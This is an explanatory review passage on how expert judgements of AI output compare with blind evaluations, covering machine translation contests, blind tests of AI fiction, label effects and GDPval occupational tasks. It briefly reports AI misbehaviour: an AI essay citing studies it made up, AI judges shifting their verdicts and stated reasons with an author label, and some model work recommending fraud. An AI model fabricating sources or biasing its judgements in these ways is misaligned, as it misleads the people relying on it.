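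The human translations may have got worse, rather than the machines better. Kim and colleagues found at least one marked error in 19 to 87 per cent of the human segments, depending on the language pair and year. The human translation from Chinese into English in 2023 was clearly poor by the standard of its contest, coming 12th of 16 with 4.86 penalty points per segment against 2.10 for the winner. This was the only language pair in 2022–2023 in which the human translation did not come first.

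However, the error percentages are a weak guide to quality. A segment is counted even if it has only one minor error, and style errors, which are common in human translations, are almost never major. The human translation from English into Chinese in 2022 had errors in 86 per cent of its segments and still won. Kim and colleagues also warn that the spread partly reflects how the annotators worked, and that scores from different contests are not comparable.

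Poor human translation doesn't explain the Spanish result well. The human translation had errors in 19 per cent of its segments, the lowest share in the collection, and seven entries still beat it. In German, two separate human translations fell behind. The Japanese–Chinese result is much weaker evidence, because the human translation lost by 0.13 points per segment, or about one minor error in every eight segments.

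### The 2025 contest

Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report a larger and harder test in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The organisers used a program to predict which news articles, social media threads and video transcripts would be hardest to translate, and kept those. Most judges marked errors as minor or major, then gave each segment a score from 0 to 100, a simpler method than MQM. The organisers grouped entries into clusters whose scores differed reliably from one another. A human translation was available in 15 language pairs and reached the top cluster in six of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best or joint best machine in 14 of the 16 pairs judged, and it matched or beat the human translation in ten.

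Professionals using MQM judged two of the pairs, and the human translation was in the top cluster in both. It won outright from Japanese into Chinese, the pair it had narrowly lost in 2024, and tied with two machines from English into Korean. The shift from people to machines that Kim and colleagues describe was therefore incomplete.

Who judges the translations may still matter. Fifteen language pairs included a human translation. Professional translators, joined by linguists in two cases, judged six of these pairs, and the human translation was in the top cluster in five. Students, researchers, selected crowd workers and others judged the other nine, and the human translation was in the top cluster in one. This resembles the pattern of 2018 and 2021, but the two groups judged different languages and the work of different translation agencies, so the judges may not be the cause of the difference.

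A translation researcher rechecked the crowd's marks on the Serbian translations. The crowd had missed errors, including non-existent words, and raised false alarms by marking correct passages as errors. It had also penalised some segments heavily just for using the Latin alphabet. The researcher then marked 40 documents afresh and found that the official scores might have underrated the human translation, though Gemini's was still clearly better.

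The researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which error counts don't capture. They made up about 4 per cent of the words in the human translation, 3.5 per cent in Gemini's, and nearly 6 per cent in that of a middle-ranked system that made many grammatical errors. Literary texts received the highest scores of any type, but the organisers worry that a translation can be free of errors and still lose the author's voice. The same problem complicates expert judgements of AI-written fiction.

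Results for less widely used languages were very uneven. From English into Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 out of 100 and the best machine translation 77.6. From English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6. Gemini also came first from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, but its score of 9.8, against 9.6 for the human translation, is no evidence that it translated well. Systems often produced Swahili instead of Maasai, and the judges agreed with each other less than for any other language pair for which the organisers measured agreement.

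These human translations are also not the best people can do. Agencies produced them to a brief, and Kocmi and colleagues note that such work does not necessarily get the editing that a sworn translation or a published novel would. The translations are a fair baseline for a customer choosing between a machine and an ordinary agency, but not for a publisher choosing a literary translator.

Professionals correctly judged the machine translation systems of 2020, which cruder ratings had ranked wrongly. In 2021, good measurements supported the claim that professional translators still beat the best machines from English into German. By 2024, the same kind of measurement contradicted it. Professionals could still detect errors, but their earlier verdict was out of date, and researchers knew this only because they had kept testing. In other language pairs, a similar verdict still held in 2025.

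### Fewer human translations to compare

Comparing human and machine translation is becoming harder. In 2018, Toral and colleagues recommended that experienced professionals translate test sets from scratch, partly because they suspected that some of Microsoft's "human" translations were poorly corrected machine output. In its plans for the 2026 contest, WMT (2026) encouraged translators to post-edit, which means correcting machine output, and said that many language pairs would have no human translation. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) count ten pairs with neither from-scratch nor post-edited translations and describe building substitutes from the output of seven models.

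The team also found a weakness in the automatic scoring programs that researchers use alongside human judges. When they used these programs to choose the best translation of each document, about 150 of the 3,277 choices were in the wrong language. Most were fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, and a reader of Kazakh would have rejected the Russian text at once.

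The tests also keep getting harder. *North Small Translate*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Cohere, describes the older WMT24++ test set as mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than the 2026 test set. A human translator's lead or deficit against machines on one year's texts may not carry over to the next year's.

Human entries did remain in some language pairs in 2026. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), by the same three researchers as *REBEAL*, used a language model to rank the entries. Post-edited translations had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The model may have ranked translations higher for being polished. It may also have ranked them higher for staying close to the source and lower for being freer, much as Freitag and colleagues believe crowd workers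 did with translation P. The researchers say that only human judgements can show which explanation is right.

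## Whether expert readers of fiction react to quality or to signs of a machine

Researchers can't check a reader's dislike of a short story against a ground truth, as they can check a translator's objection against the source text, so they can't calculate a critic's hit rate or false-alarm rate. They can only hide who wrote each text, record which one readers prefer, see how often readers agree with each other, and ask for their reasons.

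An expert who dislikes a piece of AI-written fiction may find it bad by the standard they would apply to any writer, or may have marked it down because they recognised that a machine wrote it. Only the first reaction is evidence that the model writes badly.

### A contest in imitation

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three AI models. All but one of the writers came from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) courses in creative writing, the usual training for literary authors in the United States. Three writers imitated each of 50 well-known authors, including Virginia Woolf and Han Kang. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style, and a summary of a real passage, from which they wrote their own version in up to 450 words. They earned $75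 for each piece and had no time limit.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all 2024 models, received the same instructions and examples. For a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o summarise each passage. They then trained a separate version of the model for each author to write the passages from the summaries. They excluded the contest passages from this training and checked that the results did not copy the books.

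The 28 writers also served as judges, though never of their own work. The other judges were 516 college-educated readers from Britain and the United States, hired through the research site Prolific. Judges saw two unlabelled excerpts with the same content, one by a person and one by a machine. In some trials they chose the better written excerpt. In others they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, which produced 10,920 choices.

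### What the odds ratios mean

Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If readers choose the AI excerpt in 75 of 100 pairs, its odds of winning are 75/25, or 3. The human excerpt wins the other 25, so its odds are 25/75, or one third. The odds ratio divides one by the other:

odds ratio = AI's odds of winning / human's odds of winning = 3 / (1/3) = 9

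A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. Because every win for one side is a loss for the other, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, which makes preferences look larger than they are. The share of choices that went to the AI is √r / (√r + 1), where r is the ratio. The table gives both the ratio and the share.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Share choosing AI |
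|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

The paper describes the trained readers' ratios for prompted AI as "six- to eight-fold preferences" for human writing, but these readers chose the human excerpt nearly three times as often as the AI one. General readers leaned towards the AI excerpts on quality and had no clear preference on style. Both groups read the same excerpts, so this is good evidence for the descriptive part of the heuristic, that people who know more about writing think less of AI writing.

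Fine-tuning reversed the trained readers' preference, so that they now favoured the AI. The reversal was large on style but modest on quality, where the margin of error runs from about 52 to 63 per cent. General readers favoured the fine-tuned AI by a wider margin on both questions, so some of the gap between the groups remained.

With prompted AI, trained readers also agreed with one another about quality more than general readers did. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges. It was 0.41 for trained readers and 0.08 for general readers. Given how often each group chose the AI, this means that two trained readers agreed on about 77 per cent of pairs, compared with 61 per cent expected by chance. Two general readers agreed on about 55 per cent, compared with 51 per cent by chance. General readers leaned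 towards AI as a group, but knowing one general reader's choice barely helped to predict another's.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report on the same 28 writers with a smaller group of 131 general readers. They count each pair once, by majority vote, which tends to make a preference look stronger. Trained readers preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 per cent of pairs when the AI was prompted, but the AI excerpt in 62.2 per cent when it was fine-tuned. Unlike the larger study, this one found no significant difference between trained and general readers after fine-tuning. It had only five general readers per pair, compared with about 20 in the larger study, so it was less able to detect a modest difference.

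### Machine mannerisms

To find out what trained readers disliked, Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every excerpt through Pangram, a program that estimates how likely a text is to be machine-written. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted AI excerpts, 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Trained readers' odds of choosing an excerpt fell by a factor of 6.3 for style and about 7.5 for quality from the bottom of Pangram's scale to the top. General readers did not penalise excerpts with high Pangram scores.

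This result confirms that trained readers disliked the AI excerpts, but it cannot show that the mannerisms Pangram detects were the reason. Pangram scored most human excerpts near 0 and most prompted AI excerpts near 1, so in this round its score was little more than a label for who wrote the text. The two factors are almost the same as the reciprocals of the odds ratios for prompted AI (1/0.16 is 6.3, and 1/0.13 is 7.7).

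A more specific explanation is that the readers were reacting to clichés. The researchers had Claude list the clichés in each excerpt, and two of them separately removed expressions they didn't consider clichés. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two variables a third accounts for. For the prompted excerpts, cliché density accounted for 16.4 per cent of the link between Pangram's score and the trained readers' choices. Cliché density and two other measured features of style together accounted for 25.4 per cent. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for 1.3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero.

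Clichés therefore explain part of the trained readers' aversion, but three quarters of it came from something the researchers did not measure. This may have been other mannerisms, such as over-explanation and mixed metaphors, or deeper faults that accompany them.

Judgements of quality and style were also more closely correlated when the AI was only prompted. Among trained readers the correlation was 0.64 with prompted AI and 0.39 after fine-tuning; among general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that trained readers probably noticed "AI-ness" in the style and judged the quality lower because of it. A simpler possibility is that clichés make an excerpt both badly written and unlike Virginia Woolf, so readers should judge it lower on both counts even if they aren't considering whether a machine wrote it.

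### A flaw or a shortcut

Some evidence suggests that the mannerisms are real flaws. Writing teachers objected to clichés long before chatbots existed, and the trained readers gave reasons that would count against any author. Two of them compared the same two imitations of Annie Ernaux, in which a working-class girl eats in an expensive restaurant. Both said one version explained too much and preferred the other, in which the narrator watches another girl eat yogurt and remarks, "In those days, I didn't know what yogurt was." All three trained readers rejected Gemini's imitation of Junot Díaz because its ornate, poetic prose sounded nothing like his mix of Spanish, slang and literary flourishes.

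Agreement among trained readers also suggests that they were reacting to quality. Their kappa for quality rose from 0.41 to 0.67, or about 84 per cent agreement on each pair, once fine-tuning hid the usual signs of a machine. If they had only been spotting those signs, they should have agreed less. They evidently shared a standard that didn't depend on them. However, there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, each used in three pairs, so a few very good or very bad ones could have raised agreement.

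On the other interpretation, trained readers had learned to associate certain writing habits with machines and judged quality by them. They might then mark down a text for a harmless phrase that sounded like ChatGPT, or overlook a weakness in a text that did not sound like it. This method would work as long as machine prose was usually bad, but would fail when fine-tuning removed those habits.

The reversal after fine-tuning fits both explanations, because fine-tuning removed clichés but also changed the vocabulary, rhythm and narrative voice. Trained readers may have changed their minds because the prose had improved or because the signs of a machine had gone. A cleaner experiment would change one thing at a time, for example by removing only the clichés from machine excerpts or inserting the same clichés into human ones. If trained readers disliked a cliché equally in both, they would be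 responding to the writing, but if they forgave it in text that otherwise seemed human, they would be responding to the suspected author.

Whether expert readers react to quality or to signs of a machine, going from their dislike of the output to a verdict on the model is a problem for the heuristic. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's majority count for quality, trained readers preferred prompted GPT-4o in 12 per cent of its pairs and fine-tuned GPT-4o in 62 per cent. The fine-tuned version was the same underlying model with further training on one author's books. The readers disliked GPT-4o's default way of writing. Anyone who concluded from that default that the model could not write well would have been right about the chatbot they were using, but would have underestimated what the model could do with more training.

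### What the writers said afterwards

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. They first sent each of them 15 pairs of excerpts in which the AI's had won. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's excerpt to a colleague's.

Several of the writers had thought they could recognise AI writing. One, who often edits school essays and thought they were good at spotting AI-generated ones, called the fine-tuned excerpts "surprising and frightening". This writer had often heard that AI only recombines clichés, but described it as "a competent writer who is sometimes kind of funny". Another had thought they could identify generic AI text by its lack of "any stylistic markers", but found that the excerpts did not fit that pattern. These writers had based their idea of AI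 prose on chatbots' default style, which misled them about text from a model trained differently.

One writer said that "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed to have chosen the AI's text than to learn that others had. This suggests that at least one judge cared about identifying the human as well as choosing the better text, although the writer said this after seeing the results.

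Another writer had been "looking primarily for just readability" and worried about having picked the easier text over the more original one. If others did the same, the blind test partly rewarded polish, and the trained readers' preference for fine-tuned AI was a mistake by their own standards. The trained readers' written reasons suggest that they usually considered more than readability. Their reasons averaged 126 words, against 79 for general readers, and more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery and the tone. General readers tended to praise writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. David Foster Wallace is famous for long sentences, but one general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of him were "unbearably long".

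Several writers decided that the value of writing lay in the process, intention or experience behind it, and not only in the finished page. It is consistent to value the work of writing for its own sake, and many of them may have done so all along, though a sceptic might say they changed their standard after the machine did well. But their position means giving up the claim that a good reader can always tell from the page that the machine's writing is worse.

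The interviews cannot show how common these reactions would be in other circumstances, because the writers received only pairs the AI had won and none of the many in which trained readers had chosen the human.

### Limits of the contest

Imitating an author from a summary is a small part of writing fiction. The models did not have to invent a plot, develop a character or hold a reader's attention for 300 pages, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say models at the time could not sustain a long narrative by themselves. They rightly argue that a longer work must also have the voice and quality an excerpt shows, but a novel with good sentences throughout can still fail.

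The human baseline was also unusual, because the AI competed with early-career writers imitating Woolf or Rushdie. The researchers left out the original writers' work because readers might recognise it. They acknowledge in the companion paper that MFA writers may not be especially good at imitation. The writers had 20 excerpts to study, plus whatever they had read before, while each fine-tuned model had trained on the author's books. This may help explain why fine-tuned AI won by much more on style than on quality.

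Using the same people as writers and judges could have affected the results in either round. They had learned to write in similar courses, so they may have recognised and preferred each other's habits. One of them compared "the homogenizing voice of AI" with the effect of MFA programmes on their students. They also had a professional interest in human writing winning. Both biases would exaggerate their dislike of prompted AI but would not explain why they preferred fine-tuned AI, so the second result is harder to dismiss than the first.

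The models are now about two years old. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about an AI storytelling tool built with writers, lists their familiar complaints about AI fiction: repetition, clichés, missing subtext, and moralistic, predictable endings. It adds that newer models appear to be writing better, but its example is an experiment by Chakrabarty's team on fine-tuned models, so it is not independent evidence about prompted ones. In March 2026 more than 86,000 people took a blind quiz in *The New York Times*, and 54 per cent preferred the AI passages, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. That is close to the 57 per cent among their own general readers, but it is little evidence of what trained readers prefer.

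AI prose still shows signs of machine authorship. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2 can recognise AI prose as well as specialised detectors. Its test set includes short stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models, and the leading models can often also identify the company whose model wrote a text. But readers may not mind the patterns that a program can recognise. Researchers would have to repeat the blind test with current models to know whether trained readers still prefer human fiction to the prompted fiction of 2026.

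### What expert and lay readers look for

Earlier studies disagreed about whether AI fiction was any good. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain this by differences between readers. They combined five collections of blind ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, range of topics and changes of mood. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features helped the prediction most.

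A program then sorted the readers into two groups using these features but no information about their expertise. One group was mostly lay readers and the other mostly critics and professional writers, with literature students in both. For the lay group, the useful features concerned sentence structure, vocabulary and ease of reading. For the expert group, they were more often the range of topics, the rhythm of sentences, the variety of rhetorical devices and the handling of emotion. The human stories that experts favoured were less cheerful on average and varied more in mood. Their sentences also followed less predictably from one another, which a lay reader might experience as poor flow.

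This matches the reasons readers gave in the imitation contest, but the evidence is weaker than the neat division suggests, because each collection had different readers, AI models and human authors. The table shows the four collections for which Marco and colleagues describe how often readers preferred AI writing.

| Readers | Human authors | AI models | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small model, BART | 57.6% |
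| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23.0% |
| 6 critics and scholars | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | *New Yorker* authors | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2.2% |

The more expert readers were also given work by more expert human writers, so the critics may have rejected AI more often because they were critics or because its stories were compared with those of Pron and *The New Yorker*. Comparing the two groups of readers raises the same problem, because they read different collections. If stories in one collection differ mainly in mood and those in another mainly in sentence length, different features will predict the ratings even if the readers share the same taste. The expert profile is also based on only 13 people. In the imitation contest, by contrast, trained and general readers judged identical pairs, so differences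 between the texts cannot explain why they disagreed.

If the two profiles are nevertheless roughly right, a general reader who wants clear prose and a critic who wants an unfamiliar voice can disagree about the same page and each judge it accurately for their own purpose. An expert's poor opinion of AI fiction then predicts what other experts will think of it much better than it predicts whether other people will enjoy it.

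### What a label does to a judgement

People who complain about a chatbot usually know that a machine wrote the answer. A label effect is a change in someone's rating because they are told, or believe, that a machine made the work.

Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, tested whether being told who wrote a passage affects how readers judge it. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book from 1947 that tells one anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 ways. They took 30 of the exercises from Barbara Wright's English translation and asked GPT-4 to retell the anecdote in the same styles. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages, choosing the one in each pair that better matched the named style. One group saw no authors' names, another saw the true names, and a third saw the names swapped.

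People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 per cent of the time when the passages had no author labels, 47.8 per cent when the labels were true, and 61.5 per cent when they were false. All three groups read the same text, so the writing cannot explain the 13.7-point difference between true and false labels.

Some of the label effect may come from Queneau's reputation. The human label named him and his translator, while the AI label named GPT-4, so people may have been deferring to a famous author as well as marking down a machine. Haverals and Martin found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with more neutral labels, but the judges in those repeats were AI models. In the main experiment, 13 AI models showed a label effect of 34.3 points, two and a half times the human one. The models' written explanations often changed with the label. A model might praise Wright's phonetic spelling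 of Cockney as authentic under her name and dismiss it as caricature under GPT-4's. The researchers did not ask the human judges for reasons, so the experiment does not show whether people change their standards in the same way.

One exercise was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e", so anyone could check whether it followed the rule. Wright's version contained no "e", while GPT-4's contained nine. When the labels were true, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, compared with 6 of 33 when a false label credited it to Queneau. The numbers are small, but the human label did not make the rule-breaking text more popular. A label may have less influence when judges have something definite to check, which would help experts in fields with clear standards more than critics of fiction.

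Readers who suspect that a text is AI-written may judge it differently even when it is unlabelled. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, gave people two unlabelled essays on one topic, and about nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's. Those who gave the AI's essay the higher mark praised its logic and evidence, including references to studies that the AI had made up. Those who gave it the lower mark said that it lacked reasoning and examples, and were more likely to doubt AI's logic in general. The researchers conclude that existing opinions of AI shaped the marks. But participants gave those opinions alongside their marks, so the essay may equally have shaped the opinions. The study also used only one pair of essays.

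The contest with prompted AI was blind only for judges who could not guess the author. Trained readers chose prompted AI for quality about 30 percentage points less often than general readers. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, readers chose AI text 7.5 points less often when they knew who had written each text. If only the trained readers guessed which texts were AI, and they reacted as strongly as those readers, suspicion would explain about a quarter of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the tasks differed and people with a career in writing may react more strongly. The round with fine-tuned AI was closer to a blind test because its excerpts lacked the usual signs of AI writing.

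None of these experiments compared how professionals judged work in their own field with and without labels. Expertise could reduce the labels' effect by giving people more to check, as the lipogram did. It could also increase the effect, because professionals have more to lose if the machine is good.

### When authorship is evidence

Taking the author into account can be reasonable. Suppose that 1 in 20 dosage tables from one source contains a mistake, compared with 1 in 200 from another. It makes sense for a pharmacist to check the first source's tables more carefully, because knowing the source helps predict errors the pharmacist hasn't yet looked for. Once the pharmacist has compared every figure in a table with a reliable reference, knowing the source no longer helps, and marking the table down for its origin would count the same evidence twice.

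Haverals and Martin's participants could read both passages in full and only had to decide which matched a style. Knowing who wrote each passage could add little to what they learned from reading it, so the shift looks like bias. But someone deciding whether to buy a 400-page novel after reading one page has to guess the quality of the rest. If AI novels have so far tended to lose coherence in the middle, the label is a reason to expect that this one will too. That reason is weaker if the evidence comes from older models, so the label's usefulness depends on how well the buyer knows current ones.

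A reader may also care about the author for reasons that have nothing to do with errors. One of the passages in the imitation contest came from a book in which Annie Ernaux describes her own childhood. It begins, "My father tried to kill my mother one Sunday in June". Part of its force is that someone remembers the event. A machine could produce the same sentence, but it would be worth less to a reader who wants testimony, because no memory would be behind it. Readers of fiction can also want a human author without misjudging the text. One of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said that people buy books expecting that "there's another mind at work".

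A preference for human authorship is a reason to read human authors and for publishers to disclose when a machine wrote a book, but it is not evidence that the machine's sentences are clumsy or its characters flat. A critic who wants to claim that can test it by listing the text's faults before learning who wrote it, then checking whether the list changes afterwards.

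## The questions experts ask and the standard they apply

An expert can be right about every fault they find in a model's answers and still misjudge the model, because their questions may be harder than the ones most people ask and they may not know how many faults a colleague's answers would have contained.

### A harder sample

People who test a chatbot on their own subject usually ask about a disputed case, an exception that catches out juniors, or a paper that people often cite wrongly, rather than what a first-year student would ask. Such questions are good for telling a strong model from a weaker one, which is why Miessler recommends them, but they are a poor guide to how a model handles ordinary questions in the field.

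Suppose a model answers 95 per cent of routine questions correctly and 60 per cent of hard ones. The share of right answers a person sees then depends on *h*, the share of their questions that are hard:

share right = h × 0.60 + (1 − h) × 0.95

An expert who tests the model on a set of questions that are 80 per cent hard sees it get 67 per cent right. A user whose questions are 5 per cent hard gets right answers about 93 per cent of the time. Both figures are correct, but a user who takes the expert's figure as a forecast will expect an error in about one answer in three instead of one in fifteen, overestimating the error rate nearly fivefold.

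An expert who keeps separate counts for hard and routine questions can correct for this by putting the user's mix into the formula. But the test may contain too few routine questions. If 40 of 50 questions are hard, the ten routine ones are barely enough to distinguish a model that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 85 per cent of the time.

Experts are sometimes right to test a model mainly on hard questions. Of every 1,000 questions the user asks, 50 are hard. The model gets about 20 of those wrong, along with about 48 of the 950 routine ones. If every mistake does equal harm, the hard questions account for about 30 per cent of the total. If a mistake on a hard question does 50 times as much harm, they account for about 95 per cent, and the user should care more about the model's 60 per cent accuracy on hard questions than its 93 per cent accuracy overall. A pharmacist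 can therefore reasonably test a model mainly on dangerous drug interactions.

Users can't always tell which of their questions are hard. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. One agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not tell her that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, because a seller must normally have lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. If her sale fell through and she waited a year, she could unknowingly lose the tax break. Anna thought she was asking a simple question about two dates, and a reader who knew no more than she did would have marked the answer correct.

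### Perfection, one's best work, or a colleague's

An expert who finds an error in a model's answer still has to judge what it implies about the model, and that depends on the standard the expert applies. The harshest standard is perfection, which no professional meets either. A more common one is probably the answer the expert would have written with a free afternoon and an interest in the problem. Clients rarely get that answer, and usually get one written between meetings by whoever was available.

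An expert may find five real faults in a model's memo without learning that an ordinary colleague's memo on the same task has six. That comparison is the useful one for someone choosing between a model and a professional. For someone who can't afford a professional, it may be more useful to compare the model with a search engine or with no help at all.

### Blind comparisons in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built to supply this baseline. The test covers 44 occupations, ranging from law and nursing to real estate, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US economic output. Within those sectors, OpenAI chose the occupations that earn the most in total and that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a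 request, usually with files to consult, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, report or slide deck. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

At least three people reviewed every GDPval task. Professionals rated the 220 tasks that OpenAI later published at 4.5 out of 5 for how well they represented the occupation, but only 3.3 for difficulty. The tasks are therefore closer to ordinary work than to the questions an expert might invent to make a model fail.

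For the published tasks, other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, and the graders explained their choices in writing. Each model attempted each task three times, and three people graded each attempt. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Some graders may therefore have guessed which model produced the work, and a label effect could then have changed their rankings.

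The best model of 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half" of the tasks in the first version of the paper and later corrected it to "just under half". GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent and GPT-4o, an older model, 12.5 per cent.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that by April 2026 GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in 84.9 per cent of comparisons, Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3 per cent. The professional's work beat the best model's in 52.4 per cent of comparisons in 2025, but beat GPT-5.5's in only 15.1 per cent. An expert who tested the best model of 2025 could reasonably conclude that it usually fell short of a competent colleague, but on tasks like these the same conclusion about GPT-5.5 would be wrong.

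Since then, developers have mostly reported how models rank against one another on these tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives scores on a version called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings, a chess system in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one side beats the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,748 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,494, which on the usual chess scale means the newer model should win about 81 per cent of the time. Artificial Analysis, which publishes a revised edition of that ranking, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866. These ratings show continued improvement, but not how often the newest models beat a professional.

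The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. In 2025 the models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The strongest models nearly matched professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, while in some other sectors every model did badly. Two professionals could each have tested the same model fairly, on typical work from their own jobs, and reached opposite opinions.

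Results also varied by format. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 48 per cent of the time on PowerPoint files but only 14 per cent on plain text. Graders may have rewarded attractive slides, since Claude was especially strong on layout. But the plain-text tasks came from different occupations and asked for different things, so format may not be the cause.

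### What losing to a professional means

A blind comparison shows which piece of work is better, but the worse piece may still be good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it had lost. About 3 per cent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. About 26 per cent were for work that was unfit for use but not dangerous. In 23 per cent, the new grader disagreed with the original one and thought the model's work was better. In the remaining half or so, the model's work was usable but weaker than the professional's.

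Two experts can agree on every fault in a model's output and still give opposite verdicts if they ask different questions. When the output is usable but worse than the experts' own work, the one who asks "Would I have done this better?" will reject it, and the one who asks "Could a client use this?" will accept it.

The paper also works out when a professional would save time by trying the model first. The professional lets the model do the task, reviews the result, and does the whole task again if the result isn't good enough:

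expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × professional's own time

Here *w* is the model's win rate. On average, a professional needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. With GPT-4o the expected time is 464 minutes, so a professional who followed this rule would have been faster without the model. With GPT-5 it is 360 minutes. Because the models took only a few minutes per task, the break-even win rate is roughly 109/404, or 27 per cent.

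Below that rate, an expert who calls a model useless may be right about their own work, even if the model outperforms a professional in one case out of five. The calculation understates the models' value, because it treats all work that fails to beat a professional's as worthless. It also assumes that the user can review the work, which a lay reader usually cannot.

### How far one expert's verdict can go

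When two professionals graded the same piece of work in GDPval, they agreed 71 per cent of the time. If one grader chose a tie and the other chose a win or a loss, GDPval counted that as half an agreement. Two graders choosing at random would score about 50 per cent when the model and the professional are evenly matched. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

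If one lawyer finds a model's contract worse than a colleague's, another lawyer in the same field might well prefer the model's. This is more of a problem for an expert who has read one contract than for GDPval, which averages nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. Random disagreement makes a difference between two sources of work harder to detect, but it doesn't create one.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a study from Johannesburg, examines expert disagreement more closely. Seven specialists in fields such as oncology, pathology and virology appraised 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists read each paper and filled in a long questionnaire about the strength of its evidence. Four models filled in the same questionnaire: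 GPT-5, the smaller GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. The specialists did not see the models' answers.

At least two of the three experts gave the same answer to 92 per cent of the multiple-choice questions, but if three people chose at random among four options, at least two would match 62.5 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers thought that alpha overstated the disagreement, and experts did reach opposite conclusions in only 4 of 336 cases, for instance when one said that a paper supported the link with cancer and another said that it refuted it. On rating scales, all three experts gave different scores in about a fifth of cases, though the scores were usually adjacent.

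The experts differed most when they judged methods. When asked an open question about a study's limitations, they tended to name different ones without contradicting each other. One set of questions let them tick any number of reasons for a judgement. Some experts ticked "appropriate methodology" where others ticked "inappropriate methodology", and the researchers dropped the whole set.

How much weight an omission deserves depends on what the answer is compared with. The researchers pooled the three experts' written answers to 75 questions and found that 67 of GPT-5's answers left out something in the pooled version. But 62 of the 75 also included something that the paper supported and none of the three experts had mentioned. When compared with one expert at a time, GPT-5's answers overlapped about as much as two experts' answers did with each other, although GPT-5 itself did the scoring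 for that comparison. An expert who has built up a mental list of everything that matters about a paper, partly from years of talking to colleagues, is applying the pooled standard, which few of those colleagues would meet on a first reading.

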